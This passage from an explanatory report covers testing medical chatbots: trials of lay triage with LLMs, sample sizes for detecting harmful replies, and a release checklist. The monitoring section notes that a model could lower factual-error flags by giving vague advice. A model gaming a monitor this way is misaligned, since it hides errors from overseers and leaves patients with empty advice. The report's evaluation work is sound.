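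Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

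Information went missing at two points. The table shows the first, as people often left out symptoms that the models needed.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and people supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble judging which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at picking out the right ones.

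These participants had to judge which medical explanation was true and couldn't, which is a reason to be cautious about non-directive advice. A tuned model might help more by asking about missing symptoms and saying which explanation is most likely than by politely listing three.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these problems. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

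The participants used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they may have been less careful than someone with real chest pain.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler trial with 600 adults in Germany. Participants read a real patient's written description of symptoms, then chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

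| Source of advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The participants saw a finished reply instead of having a conversation. ChatGPT had the full description of the symptoms, so missing details can't explain why its advice didn't help. This design would suit a first test of tone. A developer could randomly show people either the original or the tuned model's reply to the same message, then see whether one leads to better decisions.

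In the most recent of these trials, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 adults used a chatbot in Google's health app to prepare for their own appointments. Everyone used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with different system prompts. One prompt was minimal, while the others had the chatbot guide people through describing their problem, learning what to expect and choosing questions for the doctor.

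| Result | Minimal prompt | Guided prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patient was satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinician found the preparation complete | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The guided prompts helped on every measure except safety, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so neither set of ratings could have replaced the other. Too few people reported back after their appointments to show whether the preparation improved the visit. Since only the prompts differed, the trial also shows how much a developer can gain without training the model.

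None of these trials compared a model before and after preference training. A trial that did would randomly assign people to one of the two versions, with the share who chose the right level of care as its main result. It should separately count people who underestimated an emergency, and record how much all participants liked the replies without treating that as a measure of success. With 600 decisions per group, as in Bean and colleagues' study, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in correct choices from 44% to about 52%.

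### How many replies a test needs

Tan and colleagues conclude that their guided prompts didn't compromise safety, but the clinicians reviewed only 272 conversations. They rated safety below "good" in 3 of 83 conversations with the minimal prompt and 12 of 189 with the guided prompts. Allowing for chance, the guided prompts could have been from about 3 percentage points safer to 8 points less safe. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, especially in a small test.

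Suppose the original model gives harmful replies 2% of the time, and the developer wants to know if tone training has raised this to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replies needed from each model is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of certainty. For rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800.

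| Rise in harmful replies | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |

Clinicians would need about 250 hours to read 3,800 replies from each model at two minutes per reply. Giving both models the same messages reduces the work, because the comparison then depends only on the messages where exactly one model gives a harmful reply. If only the tuned model's reply is harmful on 1.5% of messages and only the original's is harmful on 0.5%, about 1,600 messages are enough.

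A model judge can also screen every reply first and pass suspicious ones to clinicians. But clinicians should check a random sample of the rest too. If the judge clears 7,300 replies and clinicians find no harm in a random sample of 500, as many as 44 harmful replies could remain.

If a model's true rate of harm were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no harm in 500 replies would be 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5%. Finding no harm in 500 replies therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 harmful replies in every million. When a test finds no harm, dividing 3 by the number of replies gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate.

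The same rule applies to trials with patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%.

These calculations assume that every message is different. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. With 415 unrelated messages, the margin of error would put the rate between about 4% and 8%. The study's range is wider, from 1.8% to 15.9%, probably because all 15 chatbots answered the same small set of messages.

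NOHARM's variants have a similar limitation, because a model that gets a case wrong usually gets its variants wrong too. The correlations that Wu and colleagues report imply that the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated ones. A developer who needs 3,800 replies can't get them by rewording 100 messages 38 times.

### Monitoring after release

Some harms are too rare to find before release, so testing has to continue afterwards. OpenAI runs automatic monitors on health conversations in ChatGPT, which total billions of messages a week. In June 2026, it reported that the share of replies flagged for at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

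A fall that large probably reflects a real improvement, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Flags also don't measure harm. A model could get fewer flags by becoming vague, because advice like "Call your doctor if you're worried" contains hardly any facts to check. A monitor for factual errors would miss most omissions too, and these were the main source of severe errors in NOHARM.

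We can't attribute the fall to preference training either, because OpenAI changed the model during those two months by releasing GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and people's questions may have changed as well. A developer can separate these causes by giving the tuned version to a small, randomly chosen group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Both groups then ask similar questions during the same weeks, so any difference in their rates of harm must come from the model or from chance.

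### A release checklist

1. Before testing, write down the highest acceptable rate of serious errors, the smallest rise that would block the release, and who has the authority to block it.
2. Test the exact combination of model, system prompt and settings that patients will use.
3. Compare it with the model from before preference training and, if possible, with one that had the same amount of extra SFT on the chosen replies.
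4. Report results separately for emergencies, home care, medicines, refusals and diagnosis. Investigate any large fall, even if the average has risen.
5. Have clinicians list the instructions that each test reply must contain, then count every one that is missing or weaker than it should be.
6. Repeat some messages with irrelevant details, distress or a false belief added. Generate several replies to each and look at the worst.
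7. Ask clinicians who don't know the source of each reply to mark its errors first and choose the better reply second.
8. Run a randomised trial in which lay people decide what to do. Don't accept higher satisfaction in place of better decisions.
9. Publish the number of different messages and the margin of error with every rate of harm, including a rate of zero.
10. Release the model to a small random group first, and keep the old version ready to restore.
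11. Have clinicians read a random sample of replies every week, including some that the monitors didn't flag. Repeat the safety tests whenever the model or its prompt changes.
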